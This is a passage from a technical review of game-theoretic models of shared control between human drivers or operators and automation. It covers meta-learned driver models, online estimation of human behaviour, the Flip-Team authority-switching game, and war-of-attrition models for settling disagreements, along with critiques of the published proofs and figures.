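This is a quantal response model. At $\lambda = 0$ the driver chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the driver comes closer to always choosing the best action. Zhao and Zhu use $\lambda = 10$, based on earlier studies of people. Given two actions, such a driver picks the better one 73 percent of the time if it is better by 0.1, and more than 99 percent of the time if it is better by 0.5. The leader plans for this spread of responses.

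To do so, it has to know what the driver values, and it can observe only what the driver does. Learning each new driver's values from nothing would take too long. Zhao and Zhu use meta-learning, which searches for a starting model that a little data can turn into a good model of any particular driver:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_\theta \Big[ L_\theta\big(g - \alpha \nabla L_\theta(g)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the type of driver, $g$ is the model of the driver's values, and $L_\theta(g)$ is the model's error in predicting that type's actions. The expression in the inner brackets is the model after one correction of size $\alpha$. The search therefore scores a starting model by how well it predicts after this correction, using separate data for the correction and the test.

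Zhao and Zhu tested the method on a simulated road with three lanes, ten positions and some obstacles. Their five simulated types of driver differed in how much they minded turning, coming close to obstacles and being far from the destination. The automation adapted its starting model to each type using ten samples of driving and 20 rounds of correction, and all five types then reached the destination. In the comparison runs, a careful driver without assistance got stuck behind an obstacle. With assistance based on the unadapted starting model, which represented the average driver, the car also failed to reach the destination.

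The adapted system recovered from some mistakes. In one run, an aggressive driver braked when such a driver would more probably have kept going, and later turned left instead of accelerating. The automation steered the car back, and the car arrived one step late.

No people took part, and the simulated drivers chose their actions by the same formula that the automation used to predict them. Real drivers may not follow that formula at all. More important for the question of who should lead, the program adopts the driver's values as the automation's own once it has estimated them. The automation then has no separate goal and leads only by planning further ahead. The design is promising for helping a driver past an obstacle, but the simulation gives no evidence about what happens when the driver and the automation disagree over where to go.

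Zhao and Zhu also note that the automation could simply recommend an action to the driver. A driver who always accepted would leave the automation in sole control, and Zhao and Zhu exclude this case by assuming that drivers make their own decisions. A driver who always accepted would also have zero share of the responsibility by Douer and Meyer's measure. If the recommendations were usually good, real drivers might well gradually come to accept nearly all of them.

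### Estimating the human during the task

Zhao and Zhu's automation adapts to a driver before a trip, but the driver can change during it by tiring or by learning how the automation behaves. Varga describes the resulting problem as circular because engineers need to know the human's cost function to design the automation, but that function changes with the design.

Varga's method repeatedly estimates the human's behaviour and redesigns the automation while the system runs. It first estimates the human's feedback gains, the entries of $K$ in the rule $u = -Kx$, which determine how strongly the human reacts to each kind of error. It then works backwards from these gains to a cost function that would make them optimal. Finally, it chooses a new cost function for the automation so that the resulting Nash equilibrium scores best on an overall objective set by the designers. This last step resembles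 a leader's choice because it anticipates the human's response, but the steering itself is not a leader-follower game because the human and the automation act simultaneously.

Varga applies the model to a road-maintenance vehicle with a mechanical arm. A human controls the arm and the automation steers the vehicle, which also moves the arm. Halfway through a 120-second simulation, Varga cut the weight that the human put on errors in the arm's position from 50 to 0.5, to represent fatigue or poor visibility. The human's main feedback gain fell from 3.16 to 0.72. An automated system that updated itself every second took on more of the work, and the arm's typical error was about one-eleventh of the error with a system that kept its original settings.

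Varga then had a person operate a simulated arm with a joystick while the system adapted in real time. The arm followed its intended path more closely with adaptation than without. This shows that the method can run with a human operator, but it is weak evidence of a benefit, and Varga leaves a statistical test with many participants to future work.

People may also differ in how many steps they reason through about what the other side expects. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) presents a method for estimating this number while a human and a robot share control. It uses level-k reasoning, in which each level is a best response to the level below. In the one-step steering example, a human who ignores the automation steers 0.5, and an automation that expects this steers −0.25. A human who expects that reply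 steers 0.625. At the next two levels, the automation steers −0.3125 and the human steers 0.656. These values approach the Nash equilibrium of 0.667 for the human and −0.333 for the automation, with most of the change in the first few rounds.

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues calculate five such human strategies before the task begins. During the task, the robot predicts how the system would move under each strategy and compares the predictions with the system's actual movement. The closer a prediction, the higher the probability the robot gives to that strategy. The robot needs to observe only the system's movement and its own input, so the method works without a sensor for the human's input. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all five strategies.

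The new method was compared with two simpler rules on a standard mathematical test system, which both sides try to bring to rest. One rule responds only to the most likely human strategy, and the other averages the robot's stored responses, weighted by their probabilities. The new method's accumulated cost was 40.1 percent lower than the first rule's and 27.5 percent lower than the second's. Most of the reduction came from the robot doing much less. The human's effort was 4 percent higher than under the first rule and 8 percent higher than under the second. To reduce the human's effort, a designer would need to give it more weight in the cost.

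All the humans in these tests were simulated, and their strategies were among the five that the robot considered. The comparison also used a single starting state. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues ran their own method from 50 starting states, where its average cost was 91.7 with a standard deviation of 53.5, but they did not report results for the two simpler rules in those runs. Because the cost varied so much, the 40 percent advantage could be considerably larger or smaller from other starting states.

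### When the model of the human is wrong

A leader relies on its prediction of the follower, and a wrong prediction can raise its cost by more than leading would have lowered it. Suppose the automation in the one-step example leads, has the goal of going straight, and predicts that the driver wants to move 1 unit to the right. It commits to an input of −0.2. But the driver has seen something on the right and wants to move 1 unit to the left. The driver's best response is −0.4, so the car moves 0.6 to the left, and the automation's input adds to the swerve it was supposed to reduce. The automation's cost is 0.40, twice what it would have been with a correct prediction and well above the 0.222 of informed simultaneous play.

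Misjudging the driver's depth of reasoning does less harm in this example, though more of the harm falls on the driver. Suppose the driver ignores the automation and steers 0.5, while the automation predicts the equilibrium input of 0.667 and steers −0.333. Compared with a correct prediction, this raises the automation's cost from 0.125 to 0.139 and the driver's from 0.813 to 0.944. Monitoring only the automation's cost would therefore hardly reveal the mistake.

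The two kinds of error are also hard to tell apart. The method of Ascencio Trejo and colleagues assumes that the robot knows the goal and that the goal stays fixed. All five strategies aim for that goal, and their probabilities must sum to one, so if a driver is heading somewhere else, the system will still match the driver to the closest strategies. It may then treat a disagreement about the destination as a difference in reasoning. Errors in the vehicle model or the measurements can also be mistaken for differences in reasoning.

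A system can estimate a human's mix of strategies more accurately by observing for longer, if there is time. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues measured the mismatch between the estimated and true mix with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence started between 0.43 and 0.47, fell to between 0.09 and 0.18 after half a second, and was at most 0.042 after eight seconds. Half a second might be quick enough for an emergency swerve, but eight seconds would not be. These figures come from simulations with perfect measurements and humans whose mix of strategies never changed. The estimator also weighted old and new observations equally, which would make it slow to adapt if a driver suddenly changed their mind.

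Continual updating can also make the combined steering unstable. When Varga's system adapts, it uses the estimated human gains to check that the steering remains stable, meaning that errors die away instead of growing. If the estimate is wrong, a system that passes the check may still be unstable with the real person, and Varga says that dealing with this requires additional methods. He adds that the estimated gains are valid only when the human behaves optimally. Tired operators, whom the adaptation is meant to help, may be the least likely to behave optimally.

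Another approach is to design the automation so that it still works when its estimate of the driver is wrong. Wu and colleagues designed such a controller for a car's speed during a lane change. Their model driver switches at random between a mode for easy conditions and one for difficult conditions, and the controller sometimes mistakes one mode for the other. Despite such mistakes, the controller guarantees that disturbances in speed do not grow as they pass to the car behind. In simulations based on recorded traffic, it reduced those disturbances and shortened lane changes. A second version, designed to intervene as little as possible, left more to the driver but was somewhat less stable and slower. The guarantee covers only drivers who fit the two-mode model, so it does not cover a driver who wants a different lane from the one the planner has selected.

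## Switching control back and forth as a dynamic game

In the steering models, the human and the automation moved the wheels at once, but many systems let only one of them act at a time. A remote operator, for example, either flies a drone or leaves it to the autopilot. The recurring decision is whether to switch control, and a good decision has to account for the drawbacks of switching itself.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) treat this decision as a dynamic game in *Flip-Team*, where each move changes the situation for the next. They introduced the model a year earlier in *Flip Co-op*. It derives from FlipIt, a computer-security game in which two opponents repeatedly take a resource from each other in secret. In the new models, the human and the automation are partners with a shared objective.

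### Who is in control and who can change it

Time runs in steps. At step $k$, $x_k$ describes the machine, such as a car's position in its lane, and $\alpha_k$ records who is in control: $H$ for the human or $A$ for the automation. At every step, each side either stays idle or acts, which means taking over or requesting a takeover. What an action achieves depends on who is in control:

| In control now | Only the human acts | Only the automation acts | Both act |
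|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No change | No change | Automation gets control |
| Automation | Human gets control with probability $p$ | No change | Human gets control |

The human can therefore keep control indefinitely, while the automation can lose control without yielding it. An override takes effect with probability $p$.

Both sides try to minimise the same expected total over $L$ steps:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[g_{L+1}(x_{L+1},\alpha_{L+1}) + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(g_k(x_k,\alpha_k) + \pi^H_k h_k + \pi^A_k a_k\big)\Big]$$

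Here $g_k$ is the running cost, such as the penalty for drifting out of the lane, and it depends on who is in control. The human's switching cost, $h_k$, represents the effort of turning to the task and the risk during the change. The automation's switching cost is $a_k$. Each $\pi$ is 1 if the corresponding side acts and 0 if it stays idle, so a side incurs its switching cost whenever it acts, even if control does not change hands.

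Because both sides minimise the same cost, a single planner could choose the actions for both. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that their game is equivalent to a multi-agent Markov decision process, a standard planning problem for agents with a common goal. They still frame it as a game because this yields simple thresholds and because a later version could give the two sides different information.

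### Staying put, overriding or agreeing

Let $v^H$ be the expected future cost if the human has control after this step, and $v^A$ the expected future cost if the automation does. The difference $D = v^A - v^H$ is the expected saving from human control. At the junction, the expected future cost is six minutes for the automation's left turn and three for the driver's route straight on, so $D = 3$. Suppose each side's switching cost is worth one minute.

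While the automation is in control, the four combinations of actions have these costs, compared with both sides staying idle:

| | Automation stays idle | Automation requests handover |
|---|---|---|
| Human stays idle | $0$ | $a$ |
| Human takes over | $h - pD$ | $h + a - D$ |

An override brings a certain loss of $h$ and avoids a loss of $D$ with probability $p$. An agreed handover brings a loss of $h + a$ and always avoids the loss of $D$. A request that the human ignores brings a loss of $a$ and achieves nothing, so it is never the best choice. The best choice is the option with the smallest expected net loss, which is $0$ for leaving control unchanged, $h - pD$ for an override and $h + a - D$ for an agreed handover.

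At the junction, an agreed handover comes to 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, a net saving of one minute. If $p = 0.8$, an override comes to 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the driver should take over. If $p = 0.2$, an override comes to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is worse than doing nothing, and the two should agree on a handover.

The only advantage of overriding an automation with the same objective is to avoid the cost $a$, at the risk that the attempt fails. People normally override a system to get past its resistance, but this automation has no reason to resist.

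While the human is in control, the only possible change is an agreed handover to the automation, which is worse than keeping control by $h + a + D$. The handover is therefore worthwhile only if $D$ is below $-(h+a)$, which is −2 in the example. At $p = 0.8$, the human should take control when $D$ rises above 1.25 and give it back when $D$ falls below −2. Between those values, whoever has control keeps it, so control does not keep switching when the two are about equally good.

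The model works backwards from the last step. At each step it adds the running cost and the cheapest option to the future cost:

$$v^A_k = g_k(x,A) + v^A_{k+1} + \min\{0,\; h-pD,\; h+a-D\}$$

$$v^H_k = g_k(x,H) + v^H_{k+1} + \min\{0,\; h+a+D\}$$

### A missing comparison in the published rule

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, a companion paper on the same model, gives a rule that applies while the automation is in control. The automation keeps control if $D < h/p$, and the human overrides it if $h/p \le D \le a/(1-p)$. Otherwise, the two agree to hand control to the human.

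The lower limit makes sense because a human who kept trying would need $1/p$ attempts on average and lose $h$ on each. At the upper limit, the loss from risking a failed override equals the loss from the automation's part in an agreed handover.

At $p = 0.8$, the rule matches the cost comparison: stay put when $D$ is below 1.25, override between 1.25 and 5, and agree on a handover above 5. But at $p = 0.2$, the rule leaves the automation in control until $D$ reaches 5, although an agreed handover is better than staying put once $D$ exceeds $h + a = 2$. At the junction, where $D = 3$, following the rule would lose the one minute that an agreed handover would save.

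The cause is that Banik and Hovakimyan's proof in *Flip-Team* omits the comparison between staying put and an agreed handover. It covers only staying put against an override, and an override against an agreed handover. Their condition $D < h/p$ correctly identifies when staying put is a Nash equilibrium. At $p = 0.2$ and $D = 3$, the human would raise the cost from 0 to 0.4 by acting alone, and the automation would raise it to 1. Neither gains by acting alone, but the cost would fall to −1 if both acted. Even partners with the same objective can get stuck, so they need a signal that lets them act in the same step.

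The omission matters only when $p$ is below $h/(h+a)$, as it is in some of the published results, because above that value an override is worthwhile before an agreed handover is. In one example, the error shrinks by 9 percent per step under human control and by 6 percent under the automation, but human control costs 20 percent more for an error of the same size. The switching costs are 0.35 and 0.2 times the squared error, so $h/(h+a)$ is 0.636. Below that value, an override never has the lowest cost, so $p$ should not affect the decision, and the best policy should be the same at $p = 0.4$ as at $p = 0.55$. Yet Banik and Hovakimyan report a policy that alternates between steps at 0.55 but not at 0.4.

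When all three options are considered, the example has the same solution for both values. If the automation is in control at any of the first 30 steps, the two should agree to hand control to the human. In the last ten steps, the automation should keep control because too little time remains for the human's faster corrections to outweigh the penalty for switching. The reported policies for low values of $p$ are therefore unreliable.

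### The override threshold

For an override ever to be the best choice, $h/p$ must not exceed $a/(1-p)$. Rearranging gives the critical override threshold:

$$p \ge p^* = \frac{h}{h+a}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if the two switching costs are equal and 0.75 if the human's cost is three times the automation's. When the state has several components, such as a car's position and heading, and $h$ and $a$ weight them differently, the threshold varies with the state between two limits that a designer can calculate in advance.

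Just above the threshold, the range of $D$ that favours an override is still very narrow. In the example with a threshold of 0.636, Banik and Hovakimyan found that overrides appeared only once $p$ reached about 0.68. At $p = 0.9$, an override was the best choice in 32 of the 40 steps.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* describes the threshold as the lowest $p$ at which human intervention is worth its cost. This holds only for overrides, because the value of an agreed handover does not depend on $p$. When $p$ is too low, the paper recommends alerting the human or reducing switching costs. Its cost comparison also supports having the automation request the handover. If $p$ stays well above the threshold, the paper suggests that the human may be intervening too much and might need more reason to trust the automation.

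### What the override probability measures

The three papers define $p$ differently. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which depends on interface delays and how the system is built. In *Principled Authority Switching*, it is the human's propensity to override. *Flip Co-op* calls it the probability of human intent and suggests it reflects a mismatch between the two sides' aims. With perfectly aligned aims, $p$ would be 1, which fits poorly with a model where the aims are identical and $p$ is usually below 1.

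The expected cost of leaving the matter to the human depends on how $p$ is defined. If $p$ is the chance that the human acts at all, a human who does nothing should incur no switching cost, so the expected cost is $p(h - D)$ instead of $h - pD$. Leaving it to the human is then better than staying put whenever $D$ exceeds $h$, for any $p > 0$. The published formulas therefore fit an override that may fail, but not an operator who may not attempt one.

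The proposed method of estimating $p$ nevertheless measures how often people try. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* looks at repeated runs of a task and takes the runs in which, at a given step, the automation was in control and was not requesting a handover. The estimate for that step is the share of those runs in which the human overrode. During a single run, the system can instead update its estimate as it goes:

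$$\hat p_k = \lambda \hat p_{k-1} + (1-\lambda)\,o_k$$

Here $o_k$ is 1 if the human overrides at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the estimate changes. If the estimate starts at 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and there are ten steps per second, the estimate falls to 0.06 after two seconds without an override. It is the same whether the driver has stopped paying attention or has been watching closely and seen nothing to correct. The paper notes that people may intervene more readily near a limit, and proposes estimating $p$ separately for different states in future work.

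Nobody has yet calibrated $p$ on real operators, which the paper also leaves to future work. Calibration would also have to test the assumption that an agreed handover always succeeds at once. The model recommends agreed handovers mainly when $p$ is low, and if $p$ is low because the operator is tired, they may also respond slowly to a request. Drivers take a few seconds on average to resume control, but a handover in the model takes one step, which is a tenth of a second in the simulations. A designer could partly correct for this by giving a tired operator a higher $h$, but that would not represent the seconds in which nobody is properly in control.

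### A simulated quadrotor

The main test in *Principled Authority Switching* is a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moves only up and down. It has 30 steps, or three seconds, to descend to a target altitude. The simulated human corrects errors faster than the automation, but at a higher cost. The switching costs are 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the automation, each multiplied by the squared error, so the override threshold is 0.6. The probability $p$ is 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight, to represent an operator who is most attentive in the middle of the descent.

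*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* compares the switching policy with three baselines over 1,000 simulated flights from random starting states. Two of the baselines never switch control. The third gives control to the human when the size of the error exceeds 1 and returns it to the automation when the size falls below 1.

| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
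|---|---|---|---|
| Automation always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6 percent lower than under constant human control and 11 percent lower than under constant automation. The paper's conclusion gives the reductions as 35 and 47 percent, which contradicts these figures.

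Flip-Team unsurprisingly beat the two fixed arrangements. Never switching is one of its options, so a correctly calculated policy cannot do worse on average than leaving control with whichever side starts. It also received the exact costs and values of $p$ that the simulation used. The test can therefore show how much the method reduces costs under ideal conditions, but not whether it would help an operator whose behaviour it had to estimate.

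The paper attributes the poor result for switching on large errors to unnecessary changes of control, but this strategy switched only half as often as Flip-Team. The timing of the switches may matter more than their number, because the model's switching cost grows with the square of the error and this strategy brings in the human when the error is large. The same assumption makes the switching cost zero when the drone is exactly on target, which is hard to believe for a person who has to look up from another task.

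The description of Flip-Team's policy also conflicts with the theory. If the automation is in control, the human overrides it from the beginning of the flight, when $p$ is 0.3, but according to the paper's own threshold, an override cannot be the best choice when $p$ is below 0.6.

### Lane keeping and a bend in the road

*Flip-Team* adds a simulated car that has to stay in the centre of a straight lane at 15 metres per second. Banik and Hovakimyan compare upper limits on the cost from any starting position of a given size. The limit is 270.2 with the automation always in control, 222.5 with the human always in control, and 230.2 with switching at fixed intervals. Flip-Team gives 219.8 if the automation starts, which they report as an improvement of 18.65 percent over constant automation. But this is only 1.2 percent better than constant human control, so nearly all of the improvement comes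 from letting the human drive. Overrides contribute nothing, because $p$ is 0.6, below the threshold of two-thirds for these switching costs.

The formulas also have a limit, which the car example shows. They use one set of numbers for each controller and step, which is exact only if the same choice is best in every state. The car's state combines its distance from the lane centre and its heading error, and an override may be best for some combinations of the two but not for others.

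*Flip Co-op* simulates a longer route with a left-hand bend between two straight stretches. The running and switching costs peak in the bend, and $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.8 as the car approaches it. In one scenario, the automation drives much of the route, including the bend, while in another the human drives most of it. The model can produce a switching plan from either set of assumptions, but how well the human and the automation actually drive the bend has to be established separately.

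### What a common objective leaves out

The model assumes that the human and the automation agree on $D$. At the junction, they share the aim of losing as little time as possible, but the driver's information alone gives a $D$ of 6 and the automation's alone gives −3. Calculating the true value, 3, requires both sets of information. Banik and Hovakimyan list games with private information as future work.

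A real conflict of aims is harder to remove. If the driver wants to stop at a pharmacy and the automation is scored only on arrival time, the two will assign different values to $D$ even after sharing all their information, so no single total cost can represent both.

*Flip Co-op* tries to cover such cases by giving each side its own costs and setting $p$ to 1. It then seeks a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a side's own cost whenever that side alone changes its action. If one exists, the two sides' problem again reduces to a single table of numbers. But while the human is in control, a potential function exists only if both sides assign the same value to $D$, which measures how much better one of them would do than the other. Their switching costs may still differ. The junction fails this condition because the two values of $D$ are 6 and −3.

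While the automation is in control, the condition always holds, because every override succeeds and the automation's request has no effect. The human then takes over whenever their estimate of the saving exceeds their own switching cost. The automation's costs do not affect the decision, so this amounts to human leadership, with the drawback already described that the automation's information goes unused.

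*Shared Autonomy*, by Banik and Hovakimyan, extends the framework to systems whose behaviour or costs are unknown. It trains neural networks to estimate the future cost under each controller, and preliminary results favour the learned policies over fixed authority. Better estimates would help when the human and the automation already agree on what counts as a cost. If they disagree, refusing a handover may be better by the automation's own measure of cost, and the model gives it no way to signal how much the handover would add to that cost.

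## The war of attrition between two options

A side that refuses a handover needs to show how much it would lose from the handover. In a war of attrition, it can do this by holding out. But whether the contest favours the side with more at stake depends on what each side knows about the other.

### When both sides know the stakes

The biologist Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study animal displays, contests without physical contact in which the animal that continues longer wins. Suppose each side loses one point per second of delay. If one side concedes at time $t$, it gets $-t$, and the other side, with stake $s$, gets $s - t$. A side that concedes immediately gets 0.

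At the junction, the driver's stake is 6 and the automation's is 3. If both sides know this, there is an equilibrium in which the automation concedes at once because the driver is ready to hold out for more than three seconds. There is another in which the driver concedes at once because the automation is set to hold out for more than six. Waiting that long would lose the automation more than its whole stake, but it never has to wait because the driver gives way. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) shows that equilibria in which one side concedes at once always exist. Each amounts to having a fixed leader, and nothing in the game ensures that the leader is the side with more to lose.

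There is also an equilibrium in which both sides hold out for a random time. A side will only randomise if it is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. Let $\lambda_A$ be the automation's rate of conceding, so that it gives way in a short interval $dt$ with probability $\lambda_A\,dt$. Waiting through the interval costs the driver $dt$ and wins 6 with that probability, so the driver is indifferent when $6\lambda_A = 1$. In general,

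$$\lambda_A = \frac{1}{s_H}, \qquad \lambda_H = \frac{1}{s_A}$$

where $s_H$ and $s_A$ are the stakes of the human and the automation. Each side's rate of conceding depends only on the other side's stake. The automation concedes at a rate of 1/6 per second and the driver at 1/3, so the driver, who has twice as much to lose, gives way first two times out of three. Raising the driver's stake to 12 makes this worse. The driver's own rate stays at 1/3, the automation's falls to 1/12, and the driver now gives way first four times out of five.

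Economists have long found this result awkward. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) calls it an implausible prediction, and *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) calls the equilibrium quirky. The result doesn't depend on each second of delay causing a fixed loss. *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) models people who each wait for someone else to volunteer for a task. Delay hurts them because they value the task's completion less the later it comes. With two people, each one's rate of volunteering again depends only on the other's gains and losses.

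In the random contest, the delay also cancels the expected gain from winning. The contest at the junction lasts two seconds on average, and each side loses 2 to the delay. The driver wins 6 a third of the time and the automation wins 3 two-thirds of the time, so each gains an average of 2 from winning. Both would do as well by always conceding at once. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) derive the same zero net gain for two contestants with equal stakes, and show that this random rule is the only evolutionarily stable one.

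### When each side knows only its own stake

In shared control, neither side can see the other's stake. This helps because each side can use a definite rule to decide from its own stake when to concede, and the other side still cannot predict when that will be.

Rothfuß bases his model of human-machine decisions on this version, adapting a derivation from a textbook by Fudenberg and Tirole. He replaces the fixed cost per second with a disagreement cost $c(t)$ that starts at zero and always rises. This cost is the same for both sides, and both know it. A cost that rises steeply near the junction acts as a soft deadline.

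Suppose a side with stake $s$ plans to concede at time $\tau$. It doesn't know when the other side will concede, but it has a belief about this, with density $g$ and cumulative distribution $G$. Its average payoff is

$$J(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} \big(s - c(u)\big)\,g(u)\,du \;-\; c(\tau)\big(1 - G(\tau)\big)$$

The integral covers the cases in which the other side concedes first, at time $u$. The last term covers the cases in which it does not. Differentiating with respect to $\tau$, the two terms containing $c(\tau)g(\tau)$ cancel, and the best plan satisfies

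$$s\,g(\tau) = c'(\tau)\big(1 - G(\tau)\big)$$

The left side is the gain from waiting a moment longer, which is the stake times the chance that the other party concedes in that moment. The right side is the extra loss from waiting, which arises only if the other party has not already conceded.

The belief about concession times has to come from a belief about stakes. Let $f$ and $F$ be the density and cumulative distribution of the other side's stake, and suppose both sides use the same rising rule $t(s)$, with $t(0)=0$. The chance that the other side has conceded by time $t(s)$ is then the chance that its stake is below $s$, so $G(t(s)) = F(s)$ and $g(t(s))\,t'(s) = f(s)$. Substituting these into the condition gives

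$$\frac{d}{ds}\,c(t(s)) = \frac{s f(s)}{1-F(s)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c(t(s)) = \int_0^s \frac{x f(x)}{1-F(x)}\,dx$$

This is the concession-time formula. The zero derivative here marks a best plan rather than a worst one. At any moment before $t(s)$, the sides that are just conceding have stakes below $s$, and for them the gain from waiting another moment exactly offsets the loss. A side with the larger stake $s$ therefore gains by waiting. After $t(s)$, by the same comparison, it does better to concede. When both sides use the rule, neither can raise its average payoff by changing its own plan, so the pair of rules is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for players with private information.

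The derivation holds only if both sides have the same belief about each other. Rothfuß's formula lets each side use a separate belief about its partner, but the step from times to stakes assumes that the partner concedes by the same rule. If drivers tend to have larger stakes than the automation, the two rules will differ, and applying the formula will no longer be each side's best response to the other.

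### Two options worked through

Let the belief be a Rayleigh distribution of scale 2, a lopsided bell shape that starts at zero, peaks at 2 and has a mean of about 2.5. For this distribution,

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{4}e^{-x^2/8}, \qquad 1-F(x) = e^{-x^2/8}, \qquad \frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)} = \frac{x}{4}$$

The integral is then $s^3/12$. With a disagreement cost of $c(t) = t^2/12$, the formula reduces to $t^2 = s^3$, or

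$$t(s) = s^{1.5} \text{ seconds}$$

A side with a stake of 1 concedes after 1 second, a side with a stake of 3 after 5.2 seconds, and a side with a stake of 4 after 8 seconds. The contest ends when the side with the lower stake reaches its concession time:

| Stakes | Ends after | Cost to each side | Total cost | Total gain from the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 s | 0.08 | 0.17 | 3 |
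| 4 and 2 | 2.8 s | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 4 and 3 | 5.2 s | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 6 and 3 | 5.2 s | 2.25 | 4.5 | 3 |

In the last row, which covers the junction, the automation gives way to the driver after 5.2 seconds, and the car takes the driver's chosen road with 2.8 seconds to spare.

During the contest, each side learns about the other's stake from how long it holds out. After four seconds without a concession, each can infer that the other's stake is above 2.5, since a side with a smaller stake would already have conceded. When the contest ends, the winner can work out the loser's stake exactly, but the loser learns only that the winner's stake was higher.

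In this equilibrium, the option with the higher stake wins whenever the contest ends in time. If both stakes exceed 4, neither side will have yielded by eight seconds. This has a probability of 1.8 percent under the belief about stakes, so the car still needs a fallback rule.

Comparing stakes assumes that both sides measure them in the same units and give delay the same weight. A driver with a stake of 4 who finds delay twice as unpleasant as the cost function specifies will behave like one with a stake of 2, and concede after 2.8 seconds to an automation with a stake of 3. The contest then favors the more patient side, and a program can wait indefinitely unless its designers add a penalty for waiting.

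### What the delay costs

With stakes of 4 and 3, the two sides together lose 4.5 points to secure an option that is better by 1, leaving a total of −0.5. Always following either side would have done better. With no delay, the total would be 4 if the driver, who has the stake of 4, led and 3 if the automation led.

Close contests waste the most, because both sides have large stakes and neither gives way early. The choice between the options also matters least in these contests. When the stakes are far apart, as with 4 and 1, the better option wins with almost no waste.

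Averaged over this belief, the higher of the two stakes is 3.24 and the lower is 1.77. Tossing a coin at once would give an average total of 2.51, halfway between them. The contest always gets the higher stake but loses an average of 1.77 to delay, which leaves 1.47. A side with a stake of 4 can expect 1.61 from the contest and 2 from the coin. Only a side with a stake above about 5 should prefer the contest, and fewer than one side in twenty has a stake that high.

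The formula implies that the average loss equals the average lower stake, whatever the belief or cost function. The contest therefore beats a coin toss only if the higher stake is, on average, more than three times the lower one. That happens when most stakes are small and a few are very large, so a contest suits disputes in which one side usually knows little that matters but occasionally knows something vital.

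A steeper cost function doesn't reduce this loss. If it is four times as steep, $c(t) = t^2/3$, every concession comes in half the time. The contest between 4 and 3 ends after 2.6 seconds, but each side still loses 2.25 points. If the cost grew without limit as the car approached the junction, every concession would come before the deadline, but the loss in points would again be the same.

How much of the 4.5-point loss is real depends on what the disagreement cost represents. Rothfuß introduces it to represent the pressure that makes people more willing to concede as a deadline approaches. If the car drives on at normal speed while the two sides disagree, settling after five seconds adds no journey time, and the 4.5 points describe some discomfort and divided attention. If the car has to slow down, or a drone has to hover on a limited battery, the loss is as real as a delay from a queue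 on the road ahead. A designer deciding whether a contest is worthwhile should measure that loss directly, because the cost function that best predicts when people concede may be a poor measure of what they lose from the delay.

### Other equilibria of the same game

Rothfuß says that the original war of attrition has a unique Bayesian Nash equilibrium. However, he proves only that the symmetric rule is an equilibrium, and other work contradicts the uniqueness claim. Riley found a family of equilibria in 1980 for one distribution of stakes. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, then showed that such families are the general case.

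Their method drops the assumption that both sides use the same rule. Let $a(t)$ be the stake of a driver who concedes at time $t$, and $b(t)$ the stake of an automation that concedes at the same time. With the general cost function and the same belief about both sides, the two best-response conditions are

$$a\,\frac{f(b)}{1-F(b)}\,b' = c'(t), \qquad b\,\frac{f(a)}{1-F(a)}\,a' = c'(t)$$

For the Rayleigh belief, the left-hand sides are $ab\,b'/4$ and $ab\,a'/4$. They are equal only if $a' = b'$, so the difference $a - b$ stays constant throughout the contest. The symmetric rule sets this difference to 0, but the conditions don't require that.

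Suppose the difference is 2. Every driver with a stake below 2 concedes at once, and any other driver wins only if their stake exceeds the automation's by more than 2. In the solution, an automation with stake $b$ concedes after $b\sqrt{b+3}$ seconds. A driver with a stake of 4 gives way after 4.5 seconds to an automation with a stake of 3, which would have held out for 7.3. The car takes the worse option, even though each side is responding as well as it can to the other.

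Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that there is always a continuum of equilibria and sort the cases by the belief about very small stakes. For beliefs like this one, the largest stake at which a side concedes immediately remains undetermined. For others, such as a uniform distribution starting at zero, neither side concedes immediately, but one can be more aggressive than the other throughout.

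Any visible difference between two sides is enough for them to settle into a lopsided equilibrium. Nalebuff and Riley point out that the difference can be unrelated to the stakes, such as age or colouring in animals. With a person and a machine, it is almost always obvious which is which. If drivers come to expect that cars give way, or that they don't, the expectation can sustain itself. Lopsided equilibria do have the advantage of wasting less time. As the difference between $a$ and $b$ grows, one side almost always yields at once, and the war of attrition becomes a leader-follower model.

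### What would make the equilibrium unique

The game has many equilibria because a side can plan to wait an hour and lose nothing extra if the other gives way after five seconds. Theorists get a single equilibrium by making such plans risky. Nalebuff and Riley do this by assuming a small chance that a contestant never gives in, so a side that plans to wait an hour will sometimes have to wait the full hour. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) explains that this works because the uncompromising opponent creates an unavoidable loss that depends on one's own willingness to hold out. Fudenberg and Tirole had earlier used a similar method for two firms in a declining industry, either of which might turn out to be profitable enough to stay for ever.

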